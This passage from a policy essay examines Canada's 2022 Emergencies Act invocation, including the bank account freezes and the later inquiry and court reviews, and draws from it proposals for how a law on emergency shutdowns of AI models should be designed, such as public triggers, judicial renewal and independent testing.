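Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has stronger rules for review than the American statute, and the government has used it once. From late January 2022, truck drivers and other protesters opposed to Covid restrictions occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. On 14 February, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. One of its orders required banks to stop serving anyone involved in the banned protests. Police supplied names, and banks could freeze accounts without court approval. The order protected banks from lawsuits if they complied in good faith.

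Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint accounts, so people who had not protested lost access to their money. An order telling cloud companies to cut off a model could similarly affect people it was not aimed at. If a company faces penalties for doing too little and is not liable for overreach, it will probably cut off more than the order requires.

The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February. The government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted. The Act then required an inquiry to begin within 60 days and to report to Parliament within 360. Paul Rouleau, an appeal judge, ran the inquiry and took evidence in public from police, protesters, cabinet ministers and Trudeau.

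His February 2023 report concluded that the government had met the Act's high threshold. He reached that conclusion reluctantly, writing that the factual basis was not overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree. He criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen once they had stopped protesting.

The inquiry also revealed facts that outsiders could not have known in February 2022. Canada's intelligence service had judged that the protests did not meet its own statutory definition of a security threat, which the Emergencies Act also uses. The service's director still advised Trudeau to declare the emergency, after being told that cabinet could read the definition more broadly. The government refused to release the legal advice behind that reading.

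The courts disagreed with Rouleau. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable, because the government had not shown a national emergency that existing laws could not handle. He also held that the orders breached the Charter's protections for free expression and against unreasonable search and seizure. Mosley acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and might have agreed with the ministers if he had been deciding with them at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026.

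Rouleau and the judges disagreed about a threshold, even with extensive evidence. Review after the event is therefore better for establishing who knew what than for settling whether an emergency was justified. It is also slow. The emergency lasted nine days, but the inquiry took a year to report, the first court ruling took almost two, and the appeal ruling came nearly four years after the protests. The accounts had been unfrozen long before any of these.

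Slow review can still influence the next decision if officials know it is coming. American law required no such inquiry into the June order. A judge with Rouleau's powers could have obtained the Commerce Department's messages from the day of the order and its evaluation of the jailbreak. California's panel proposes that the Office of Emergency Services investigate each shutdown, but an outside investigator would be more convincing, since that office helped develop the proposal and might have advised on the shutdown.

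### Design choices for an AI law

A statute's triggers should be public, and so should the government's interpretation of them. A trigger such as "imminent catastrophic risk" gives officials room to deal with a danger nobody has imagined, but it also lets them decide afterwards what they meant. Canada's statute defined its threshold, but ministers relied on a secret interpretation of it. Officials can usually disclose the legal test, even when they may need to protect their intelligence sources. They could also publish examples of what would meet the test, such as a model that helps novices break into a power company when no other available model can.

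The official who issued an emergency order should not be the one who decides whether to renew it. A judge should have to approve any order that lasts beyond the first few days. *Sloan* suggests that the law should also forbid officials from reissuing the same order under a new number. If the developer hasn't fixed a proven fault when the order expires, an ordinary regulator could keep the restriction in place under published conditions for restarting the system, so that the emergency power ends without putting a dangerous model back online.

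Officials should have to treat rival models equally, because singling out one company is the easiest way to punish it. The law could let them stop one model first, so that a dangerous model doesn't stay in service while they test its competitors. They would then have a week to test other models with similar abilities and either restrict those too or explain the difference. Under this rule, officials would have had to give that explanation in June because of Anthropic's finding about weaker models. However, an official who is wrong about one model might respond to this duty by suspending five.

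Independent technical findings would make the other rules easier to enforce. A judge deciding on an extension and a regulator comparing rivals both need more than two opposing statements. The testers would need access to the model before any emergency, as Amodei and California's panel both propose, and neither the developer nor the official who issued the order should choose them. The first order may come with only an hour's notice, so it need not wait for their report. The report could be due within five days, with a public summary. If the testers found no serious danger, the order would lapse unless a judge was persuaded to keep it.
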